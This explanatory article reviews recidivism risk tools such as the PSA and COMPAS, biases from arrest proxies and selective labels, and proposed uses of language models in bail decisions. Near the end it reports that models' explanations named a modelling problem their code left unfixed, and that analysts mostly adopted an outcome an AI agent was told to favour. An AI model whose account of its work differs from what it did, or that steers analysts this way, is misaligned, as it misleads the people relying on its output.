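# The record of recidivism prediction tools and what it teaches about AI models in justice systems

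## Risk assessment tools, predictive policing and language models in justice systems

A risk assessment instrument is a fixed procedure that uses facts about a person to score the chance of a later event, such as a new arrest. American parole authorities have used such instruments since the 1920s (Berk, 2016, *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*), and judges, prison administrators and probation officers adopted them later. Most predict recidivism, meaning reoffending. No agency has a record of every offence, so in practice the measure is a new arrest, conviction or return to prison within a set period. Predictive policing extends the idea to patrol. Police use past records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it, and direct officers accordingly.

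A language model is a general-purpose AI model trained on large amounts of text, and users can ask it for a risk estimate in ordinary words. Researchers have tested language models for predicting recidivism since at least 2022, and police forces and probation services now use or test them for clerical work closely connected to risk judgments. Criminologists, economists and computer scientists have studied the older risk assessment tools closely, and a court or county can start from their findings when a vendor proposes a language model for the same job.

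### Where the older tools act

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In some American courts, the judge has a risk score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) or from COMPAS, a commercial product. At sentencing and on probation, one of the most widely used instruments is the LSI-R, which dates from the 1990s. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, traces the LSI-R to clinical psychology and criminology rather than machine learning. Parole boards use scores when deciding whom to release, and prisons use them when deciding how closely to guard prisoners.

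On 1 December 2026, the Michigan Department of Corrections was due to begin testing a new prisoner classification system, developed with the nonprofit Recidiviz, at selected men's prisons. A prisoner's security level affects freedom of movement, supervision and access to activities such as vocational training, as Cartwright (2026) explains in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*. Despite that headline, Recidiviz says the tool follows rules and does not use AI to classify anyone, as Knutsson (2026) reported in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*. The department expects predictions of violence to become about 30 percent more accurate, but its announcement does not explain the figure. Daily Press' later article on the pilot, *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026), presented the 30 percent as a goal for reducing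 the risk of violence itself. These claims differ because a more accurate prediction prevents an assault only if staff use it effectively.

Patrol forecasting stands somewhat apart, because its output moves police officers around and so affects which crimes enter the records.

### How the PSA scores a defendant

The PSA is the easiest instrument to follow because its publisher prints the whole calculation. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists nine factors and three outcomes during release: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Each factor adds points towards one or more outcomes.

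| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
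| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Failure to appear in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Failure to appear longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

A 22-year-old arrested for drug possession might have another case still open, one earlier misdemeanour conviction, one missed hearing last year and nothing else on his record. The PSA gives him 7 points for the risk of a new arrest: 2 for his age, 3 for the open case, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. A conversion table turns 7 or 8 points into a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. He gets 4 points for the risk of failure to appear, with 1 for the open case, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing, and these convert to a 4. He gets 2 points for the risk of a violent arrest, below the 4 needed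 for the PSA's "violence flag".

Anyone can work out how a change in the facts would affect the result. Had he been 23, he would have had 5 points towards a new arrest, and his score would have dropped from 5 to 4. Had the charge been assault, it would have triggered the flag and left the other two scores unchanged. The points seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates how much each factor raises the odds of the outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the developers apparently rounded those estimates to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

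Coding the factors takes more care than the table suggests. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows only administrative records of a person's adult history, which excludes juvenile records and anything the defendant says in an interview. Staff must not complete the assessment if the state or national criminal history database is down. Two violent charges from a single incident count as two violent convictions if both end in conviction. The same publisher's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and requires each report to show the result for every factor. A defence lawyer who knows the client's record can therefore find a mistake.

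The score does not decide anything by itself. Each jurisdiction must write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, according to *How the PSA Works* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). The score is also not a probability. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* leaflet for Fresno County, California, lists an 85 percent success rate beside a new-arrest score of 2, but that rate cannot be worked out from the score alone.

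### COMPAS and the machine-learning tools

COMPAS uses far more information than the PSA, and far less about its method is public. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* describes a 60-minute assessment with 137 items and a required interview. The items cover criminal history and the current charge, as well as family, friends, recreation, personality and attitude. COMPAS is proprietary, and its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), has published only limited documentation. Outside attempts to reconstruct the method suggest it is close to a weighted sum, much like the PSA.

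COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and rank a person against other people, so a score depends on the comparison group. On the failure-to-appear scale, 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) describes "low" as clearly below average. For the pretrial scale, the developers used 2,831 felony defendants from a study in Kent County, Michigan, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). COMPAS is well known largely because of a dispute over its error rates for Black and white defendants.

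Both tools use old-fashioned statistics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning instrument in real use, the parole forecasts that Berk helped to build for Pennsylvania. These come from a random forest, a method that grows many decision trees from randomly varied samples of past cases and takes the most common answer among them. The parole board received one of three forecasts for each prisoner: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest. It also received a reliability level, based on how consistently the algorithm produced the same forecast for that prisoner. Below 0.4 counted as low and above 0.5 as high. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest* describes a second case in Philadelphia, where Berk and colleagues used a random forest to identify people on probation or parole at high risk of facing a homicide or attempted homicide charge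 within two years.

Opacity may be one reason such tools are rare, and limited data may be another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that machine learning gains most from rich material such as text, sound and images, while risk instruments use only a handful of facts, such as age, criminal record and pending charges. A pretrial file contains much more information, much of it as text, which is the best reason to think that a language model might add something.

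### How a language model produces a risk estimate

A language model takes text and computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The simplest way to get a risk estimate from one is to describe a defendant, ask whether the person will reoffend, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) did this with published records of people whom COMPAS had scored. The researchers filled in a template with each defendant's sex, age and charge, adding race in one version, and placed 50 example cases with answers before each new one.

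A user can also ask a language model directly for a risk score. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) argued for studying scores instead of yes-or-no answers, because researchers can compare a score with how often the event happens. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined such scores from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 31 datasets, without training the models for the tasks.

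The third possibility is a written assessment, which can be hard to classify. When researchers gave GPT-4o recidivism cases for *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), some replies made no prediction. Others, which the researchers called soft refusals, read almost the same but ended in a decision. A court system that logs only the final answer would lose the hedging in these replies, and one that searches for refusals might discard the decision.

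When a language model is used to predict recidivism, the wording of the prompt is part of the tool. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), which simulates a debate in a juvenile courtroom, includes several prompts for predicting rearrest within three years. One asks the model to act as a "highly experienced criminal justice risk assessment expert". Another asks it to weight each risk factor as low, medium or high before predicting, and a third supplies example cases with known outcomes. The sample description covers an 18-year-old's arrests and schooling, as well as his height, weight, ethnicity and whether he has felt depressed in the past month. The PSA's rules exclude nearly all of this information. With a language model, someone has to choose to exclude it, and the method does not require them to make that choice.

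The larger difference is that developers fitted the PSA, COMPAS and the Pennsylvania forecasts to records of what happened to earlier defendants or prisoners, while a language model usually gets no such training, or at most a few examples in the prompt. Its estimate rests on patterns from general text. That can still work. Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked for each person's risk of rearrest. GPT-5 predicted better than a conventional machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. The sample is small, and the transcripts record long conversations with the person being assessed, which bail files do not contain.

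A language model's general knowledge adds less when a defendant's file contains only standard facts. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a model judged which of two defendants was more likely to be rearrested, and a score built from many such comparisons explained nothing beyond what the recorded variables already did. This was a hard test because those variables barely predicted rearrest either.

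In a mixed design, the language model only measures the text, and a separate model trained on outcomes makes the prediction. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) applied this design to language exchanges in a low-security correctional facility, where little other data was available, and found that the text measures predicted recidivism well.

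### What language models do in justice systems now

Most current uses are clerical. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probation service of England and Wales has a language-model search function in its case management system, which finds relevant case notes even when the wording differs or the spelling is wrong. A second tool, Justice Transcribe, summarised more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026 and reportedly halved note-taking time. The service still scores risk with OASys, an instrument from 2002 that contains no AI. An official sentencing review has proposed AI-enabled risk and needs assessment, and the Ministry of Justice's action plan lists predictive tools among possible future uses.

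Other uses are being tested or sold. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reported that judges in California were testing an AI judicial assistant. Companies offer prosecutors software that drafts charges and legal memos, according to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026). Hertfordshire police tried using language models to write witness statements. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note that this saved the interviewing officers work but created more for disclosure staff and prosecutors, who had to disclose every version.

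*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 policing tasks that language models could take on within five years, many of them already in trials or prototypes. Most involve summarising, translating or drafting. One is filling in a risk assessment form from the transcript of a witness interview.

That last task is close to scoring, because if a model fills in the answers and a fixed table adds up the points, the model has in effect set the score. Researchers have begun to test this on specialist forms. *AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment* describes a proof of concept for the TRAP-18, a checklist for terrorist radicalisation. In the pilot study *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, people and language models applied the HCR-20 V3, a guide for judging the risk of violence, to the same invented cases, and the models consistently gave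 higher overall scores than the people did. A summary can also influence a decision if it leaves out a fact that would have mattered to the judge.

Direct scoring of rearrest risk by a language model remains, in these examples, something that researchers do with past or invented cases.

### A county's proposal, and the measures it needs

Suppose a county asks whether a language model may read pretrial case files and estimate each defendant's chance of rearrest. Each file contains the police report, the charge, the defendant's criminal record and past court appearances, and any staff notes. At the bail hearing, the judge would see the model's percentage and perhaps a paragraph of reasons.

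The county first tests the model on the files of 1,000 past defendants whom judges released, and compares its answers with what happened. The figures are invented, and the answers fall into three groups to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stated chance of rearrest | Defendants | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (low) | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 20 percent (medium) | 400 | 80 | 320 |
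| 60 percent (high) | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted event happens, here 200 in 1,000, or 20 percent. In this example, the county flags everyone in the high group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the event whom the tool flagged, here 120 of 800, or 15 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with the event whom it did not flag, here 120 of 200, or 60 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to have the event, here 80 of 200, or 40 percent. These measures are easy to confuse. In this example, 60 percent of the flagged defendants stayed free of arrest, although a false positive rate of 15 percent can suggest that the flag is usually right.

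Overall accuracy is misleading here, because the flag is correct for 760 of the 1,000 people, while a tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for 800.

All the error figures depend on which risk groups the county flags. If it flags the medium group as well, it misses only 20 percent of the people police later rearrest, but the false positive rate rises to 55 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of threshold as a question of values that data cannot settle.

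AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 200 people who were rearrested with each of the 800 who were not gives 160,000 pairs. The rearrested person has the higher score in 83,200 pairs, and the scores are tied in 49,600. So the AUC is (83,200 + 24,800) / 160,000, or about 0.68. That would be an ordinary result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

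Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The model is well calibrated in the low and medium groups, where the predicted rearrest rates of 10 and 20 percent matched the observed rates. In the high group, it predicted 60 percent, but 40 percent were rearrested. The AUC does not detect this error because it depends only on how the model ranks people, and replacing every 60 with a 40 would leave the ranking unchanged. A judge who reads "60 percent" at a bail hearing would still be badly misled about the defendant's risk.

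The table rests on two assumptions, that rearrest is the right outcome to count and that the county's records count it properly, so the county has to examine those first. Next, it has to compare the model's accuracy with that of existing tools and of judges working unaided, and then check the stated probabilities and the threshold. If the model passes these checks, the county can examine how its errors fall on different racial groups and whether changing a name, dialect or phrase in the file changes the answer. It also has to find out whether the reasons in the written assessment are the ones that produced the number, and how a defendant could contest them. Old files are enough for all of this, but not for observing what judges do with the advice or tracing whether their decisions alter the arrest records later used to evaluate the model, a problem familiar from patrol forecasting. Somebody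 must then have the authority to approve the system, keep checking it and switch it off.

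## Deciding what to predict and checking the outcome records

The county's test compares a language model's answers with recorded rearrests. A rearrest is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the unrecorded one of interest, here a new crime. Many crimes never lead to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites survey figures that suggest police heard about only two in five violent victimisations in the United States in 2019. Police also fail to arrest many offenders whose crimes are reported, and they sometimes arrest the wrong person.

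### When arrest misleads

Undetected crime biases a tool when the chance that an offence leads to an arrest differs between groups. If that chance were the same for every offence, recorded rates would be too low for everyone by roughly the same proportion, and the ranking of defendants would not change.

Suppose groups A and B each reoffend at 30 percent, with one offence per reoffender. Offences lead to arrest half the time in group A and a quarter of the time in group B, perhaps because more officers patrol where group A lives. The recorded rearrest rates will be 15 percent for A and 7.5 percent for B. A tool fitted to those records will rate members of A as twice as risky as members of B. It will also pass a calibration test, because its predictions match the recorded rates. A tool that gave everyone the correct figure of 30 percent would fail the same test. Its figures would look twice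 too high for A and four times too high for B, and an auditor might well report a bias against B.

The direction of the bias depends on the crime, and the bias is clearest for drug offences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Researchers have often treated arrests for violence as a safer measure because officers have less discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) checked this with police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender.

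| Offence known to police | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73 percent | 67 percent |
| Rape | 27 percent | 25 percent |
| Robbery | 36 percent | 19 percent |
| Aggravated assault | 62 percent | 44 percent |
| Simple assault | 57 percent | 43 percent |

These gaps run the opposite way from the drug gap, and location explains much of them. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. A tool fitted to records from both would therefore underestimate reoffending by people from Memphis, whatever their race. It would also underestimate the risk from sex offenders compared with people who commit assaults, because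 so few rapes end in arrest.

The records don't show why the rates differ. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Some agencies may also leave out incidents that ended without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look higher than they are. Whatever the reason, the rates vary too much to treat violent arrests as a neutral count of violent crimes.

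Small differences in detection can overturn a tool's test results. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova call people who reoffend but escape arrest "hidden recidivists." The county's table may include some. Of its 200 flagged defendants, 120 had no new arrest. If 20 of those 120 had reoffended, the positive predictive value would be 50 percent instead of 40.

The 2020 paper makes the same kind of calculation for COMPAS, whose AUC was about 0.69 for both Black and white defendants. If 5 percent of the white defendants were hidden recidivists, the true AUC for white defendants could lie anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, depending on whether those people had low or high scores. COMPAS scores also appeared equally well calibrated for both races, but just 20 hidden recidivists among the white defendants with a score of 8 would have changed that finding. That is a worst case, but 30 were still enough when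 the researchers kept the hidden cases from being concentrated at one score. In Pennsylvania sentencing data, a tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but this apparent bias could vanish if 6.9 percent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues more broadly that bias in rearrest data may explain part of the accuracy that tools appear to lose when they are made fairer, since critics who often object to this loss measure accuracy against rearrest. That argument is sound, but the paper overstates its case by adding that reliable figures exist only for arrests and not for who commits crimes. Victim surveys are a second source, and for violent crimes the racial make-up of offenders in those surveys roughly matches that of the people police arrest.

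### Why a fuller file can make the prediction worse

A bad proxy also undermines the usual advice to give a model all the information available, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) explain in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Suppose two men have each been arrested twice. The first lives in a neighbourhood where half of all offences lead to arrest, and the second in one where a quarter do. The first has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. If past behaviour is a guide, the second is more likely to offend again, but the first may be more likely to be arrested. Adding the neighbourhood to the model can then improve its predictions of arrest while worsening its predictions of crime.

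Their rule is to leave out a fact if, among people who are otherwise alike on the record, it goes with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. Only the arrest half of this condition can be observed, so the researchers had to simulate the actual offending when they tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. They compared a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The smaller model did better whenever they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in the heavily policed district offended less. The study shows that adding facts can make a model worse, but not how often this happens.

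The evidence is firmer in healthcare, where a direct measure of need exists. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict patients' medical costs, then compared them on finding patients with several chronic illnesses. The model that used 128 facts about each patient found more of them than the model that used 150, which added past spending and demographic details.

A pretrial file contains many facts like the neighbourhood. The police report gives the place of arrest, and it may describe the area or mention that officers already knew the defendant. Giving a language model only the criminal record would exclude such facts, including any that do bear on future crime.

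### Outcomes that depend less on policing

One response is to predict a narrower kind of arrest. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (2022), Laqueur and Copus used a model of New York parole cases to predict arrests for violent felonies separately from arrests of any kind. Violent crime does the most harm, and they expected biased policing to affect these arrests less. The multi-state figures support that choice somewhat for murder and rape, and less for robbery and assault.

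Records of missed court dates depend less on police work, because the court knows who came to the hearing no matter how many officers patrol the defendant's street. But a judge who fears that a defendant will attack a witness learns little from the chance that he will miss a hearing. The record also does not show whether a defendant fled, fell ill or never received the notice. The county would do better to ask for a separate estimate of each outcome, such as those the PSA provides, than for a single "risk" score.

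### Outcomes that detention hides

Even with perfect record-keeping, outcomes on release are missing for people who were kept in jail. This gap in the data is called selective labels, a name from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

Suppose 100 defendants have files that look the same. The judge detains 40 of them because of something noticed in the courtroom that the files don't mention, and half of those 40 would have missed court. Of the 60 the judge releases, 12 miss court, a rate of 20 percent. If the judge had released all 100, another 20 would have missed court, and the rate would have been 32 percent. A tool built on the released group would predict a 20 percent risk for such defendants. If the next judge relied on that figure and released all of them, more would miss court than the judge expected.

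Outcome records in real courts have a large gap. In the bail cases used as an illustration in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69 percent of defendants without bail, and 15 percent of those missed court. Judges set bail for the other 31 percent, of whom 45 percent eventually got out. The rest, about 17 percent of all defendants, were not released, so there is no record of whether they would have missed court.

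Developers have to decide how to handle defendants who were denied bail. Steging and Zbiegień (2026) tested five methods in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, using 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020 with missed court dates as the outcome. Where judges had denied bail, only 0.01 percent of cases had a missed date on record, since a jailed defendant misses court only through something like escape or death. The five methods give very different results when applied to the 100 defendants above.

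| Treatment of the 40 detained defendants | What it assumes | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the record as it stands | All 40 would have come to court | 12 percent |
| Count all 40 as failures | None would have come | 52 percent |
| Leave them out | They are no different from the released | 20 percent |
| Leave them out, but give extra weight to released people of the kind judges usually detain | The file contains everything that influenced the decision | 20 percent |
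| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released people | People with similar files behave alike | 20 percent |

None of them gives 32 percent, although the first two give figures on either side of it. The last two are statistically more refined, but they cannot help here because the files look identical. In the Pennsylvania data, the choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice between three types of statistical model, and weighting gave almost the same predictions as leaving people out. Steging and Zbiegień also raise a legal objection to filling in outcomes. A defendant cannot challenge a missed court date that never happened, because nobody can show what he would have done.

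### Two remedies and their assumptions

The first remedy is to compare strict judges with lenient ones, as *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) did for bail. Suppose a lenient colleague of the judge above releases 80 of 100 such defendants, and 20 of them miss court. The strict judge released 60, and 12 of them missed court. The additional 20 people therefore account for eight missed appearances. That is a rate of 40 percent, twice what we would expect from the strict judge's releases. Researchers can build a model on the strict judge's releases and test it on the lenient judge's.

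This works only if the two judges receive similar cases, for instance because the court assigns cases roughly at random. The arithmetic also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, and some others. Because 20 people remain in jail under both judges, the comparison can't show what those people would have done if released. Laqueur and Copus point out that if the most lenient member of a parole board releases 40 percent of prisoners, the method provides no information about the other 60 percent.

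They could not use it anyway, because their data did not identify the board members, so they looked for other ways to observe the missing outcomes. They had built their model on 4,168 men released on parole. They tested it on 6,784 prisoners who had been denied parole and were released later, when their sentences expired. The model predicted their arrests accurately overall but slightly underestimated violent ones. They also tested it on releases from 2017, when the board's release rate rose to 31 percent from an average of 20 percent in earlier years. Those predictions were accurate for violent arrests and slightly low for other arrests. Finally, they assumed that the men who stayed in prison were up to twice as risky as predicted, and still concluded that the board was holding many low-risk people.

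A county can repeat the last two checks if its own release rate has changed. The first has no close equivalent before trial, because a defendant can no longer miss court once the case ends.

The second remedy is to build the model only on people who did not receive the intervention, which for bail means people whom the judge released. Zhang and Coston (2026) set out the logic in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*. Let X be the recorded facts, T the decision (1 for detention, 0 for release) and Y(0) the outcome a person would have if released. The quantity a judge needs is the expected value of Y(0) for someone with facts X. Under certain assumptions,

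E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0],

where the right-hand side is the average recorded outcome among released people with the same facts. One assumption is that, once X is known, the decision carries no further information about how the person would behave. Another is that judges release at least some people of every kind. If they always detain defendants on a murder charge, there is nobody to learn from.

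For the 100 defendants, this remedy again gives 20 percent. The judge acted on something outside X, so the first assumption fails, and no one could detect this from the outcome data alone. The remedy still prevents the cruder mistake of counting jailed defendants as reliable. The county's 1,000 test cases already fit the remedy because judges released all of those defendants, but the results provide little evidence about the people judges now detain.

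### Decisions with other aims

A judge may correctly see that a defendant is at low risk of rearrest and still detain them for other reasons. Judges may care about a particular kind of crime or about racial inequities, and at sentencing they also weigh deterrence and retribution. New York's parole board may consider rehabilitation and retribution as well as risk. Laqueur and Copus call the error that results when researchers compare people with an algorithm on one goal and ignore the others "omitted payoff bias". They defend their own focus on risk on the grounds that most views of parole treat it as relevant, but they accept that their results partly reflect the law that allows the board to consider other things.

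Detention itself does harm, which a prediction of rearrest leaves out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a way to include it, by assigning a value to the harm from each bad outcome and from the decision to detain. Two defendants may each have a 20 percent chance of rearrest, one for shoplifting and the other for assaulting a former partner. Few judges would treat them alike if the first would lose his job in jail, but a tool that predicts "any rearrest" would give both the same percentage.

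### What a language model's answer refers to

The PSA's publisher names the three outcomes its scores predict. A prompted language model has no such declared training target. If the county asks it for a defendant's "risk of reoffending", the answer could refer to a new crime, an arrest, a conviction or a return to prison, over a few weeks or several years. The answer could also reflect how defendants fared under past practice, which kept many of the riskiest in jail, but the judge needs to know what this defendant would do if released. Writing about crime includes statistics on all of these, often under the same name.

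The prompt should therefore state the event, the period and the condition, for example "a new arrest for a violent offence before the case ends, if the court releases the defendant today". That makes the answer testable, but the model may still not follow the definition when it gives a number. One check is to ask it about the same files twice, once for any new arrest and once for a violent one. Violent arrests are a subset of all arrests, so the second figure should never exceed the first, and across many files it should be well below it. If the two hardly differ, the definition in the prompt is having little effect.

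Selective labels affect a language model somewhat differently from the older tools. A model that was not trained on the county's records has not absorbed the gaps in them, but those gaps still affect the county's tests of it because, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the test data come from the decision system that the new one is meant to improve. However, judges often see bail reports that contain far more information than the usual datasets, and a model that reads those reports might pick up some of what led a judge to detain someone. That would make the assumption behind the second remedy more plausible, though the model would still miss remarks and behaviour in the courtroom.

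### Language models that write the prediction code

County staff might instead ask a language model to build a conventional prediction tool from the records. Zhang and Coston tested whether models account for the effect of past decisions on the recorded outcomes. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for child welfare, healthcare and employment, but not bail. The tools were meant to predict whether a child would be referred again if the agency did not investigate, a patient's costs without a special care programme, and a person's earnings without job training. They counted code as correct if it used an accepted method for estimating the outcome without the intervention, such as training only on people who had not received it.

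They tested six models in August 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In September they tested five newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows the share of correct code under three of the seven prompts.

| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | August | 0 percent | 0 percent | 20 percent |
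| None | September | 23 percent | 2 percent | 78 percent |
| Plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes | August | 51 percent | 57 percent | 51 percent |
| Plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes | September | 100 percent | 99 percent | 99 percent |
| Exact target, assumption and method | August | 99 percent | 100 percent | 99 percent |
| Exact target, assumption and method | September | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

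The newer models could clearly do the task when the prompt described the problem, but mostly failed to apply the solution when it didn't. The high figure for employment may partly reflect familiarity, since those data are well known in research on this issue. The newer models' explanations often mentioned the problem while their code left it in place. Without guidance, this happened in 57 percent of their child-welfare responses, 40 percent in healthcare and 14 percent in employment. Many of these responses warned that the code predicted outcomes under past decisions, so a careful reader might have caught the error.

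The study is good evidence about the code that models write, but only indirect evidence about bail. Another language model scored the code, and its scores matched a human check of the newer models' code in 104 of 105 cases. Zhang and Coston did not run the code or test whether models detect a bad proxy such as arrest. The experiment also does not cover the county's original idea, which was to have the model read a file and estimate the risk itself.

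Staff may not correct a poor choice of outcome either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic researchers in which 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent was instructed to favour. Models can also write correct code without stating the assumption it depends on. When told to train only on people without the intervention, nearly all models did so. But the August models named any assumption behind the method in only 2.4 percent of correct responses, and the September models in 21.1 percent. A county that used such code for bail would need to know that the method assumes judges act only on information in the records.

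## Comparing accuracy with existing tools and with judges

In the invented test, the county's language model had an AUC of about 0.68. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the county would otherwise use an existing tool or a judge working without one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat these as separate comparisons, because a tool can predict better than chance and still do no better than a judge.

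### How well the older tools rank people

To improve on existing pretrial tools, a new tool would have to exceed the AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 that Desmarais and colleagues found in their 2021 review. Sentencing tools do about as well. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies that followed 597,665 people. In the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no involvement from the tool's developers, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Six of those studies tested the LSI-R, and its pooled AUC was 0.64.

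Published figures often overstate the tools' accuracy. Small studies and studies with a developer among the authors typically reported higher AUCs. The review found no independent test of OASys, the tool that probation services use in England and Wales. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias, and a common reason was that researchers could see new offences only if they happened in the same state. The reviewers acknowledge that their rating checklist comes from medicine and may be too strict for crime research. Still, a county should expect a vendor's own test of a language model to overstate the model's accuracy somewhat.

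### Why complex models gain little

Machine learning has not clearly beaten these figures. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) found that simple models that a person can read predicted recidivism as well as models too complicated for anyone to follow. Dressel and Farid's 2018 model used only age and the number of past convictions, yet it was slightly more accurate than COMPAS, which has 137 items, according to Chicago Booth's *Who Is Most Likely to Commit Another Crime?* *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) used almost the same two facts to predict rearrest, because small models had already done well on the COMPAS records.

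Young people and people with long records have a higher risk of rearrest, and a weighted sum captures that well. A more complex model predicts better only where the effect of one fact depends on another, for example if a missed hearing predicted rearrest in a 40-year-old but not in a 19-year-old. A short list of facts has few such patterns.

Richer data do not guarantee better predictions either. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reports how well models predicted hundreds of outcomes in young people's lives. The best model for predicting whether they had ever been arrested explained essentially none of the variation between people. A first arrest is a different event from a rearrest, but the result is a reason not to assume that enough background detail will show who will be arrested.

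A language model that sees only the facts in a points table is therefore unlikely to predict much better than the table. Zhang and Coston cite encouraging evidence that the written parts of a file could help. In housing services, Lee and colleagues found that training a language model on summaries of case notes could improve predictions of where clients would be placed.

### Lay people against COMPAS

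Dressel and Farid also compared COMPAS with people who had no legal training. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Twenty people judged each of the 1,000 defendants. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and adult and juvenile record, and participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, a gap small enough to make the usual argument for buying a commercial tool look weak.

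In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues objected that the experiment made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only a few facts, all relevant. After every answer they learned whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Because 48 percent of the defendants were arrested again, a participant who assumed about half would reoffend was already close to the actual rate.

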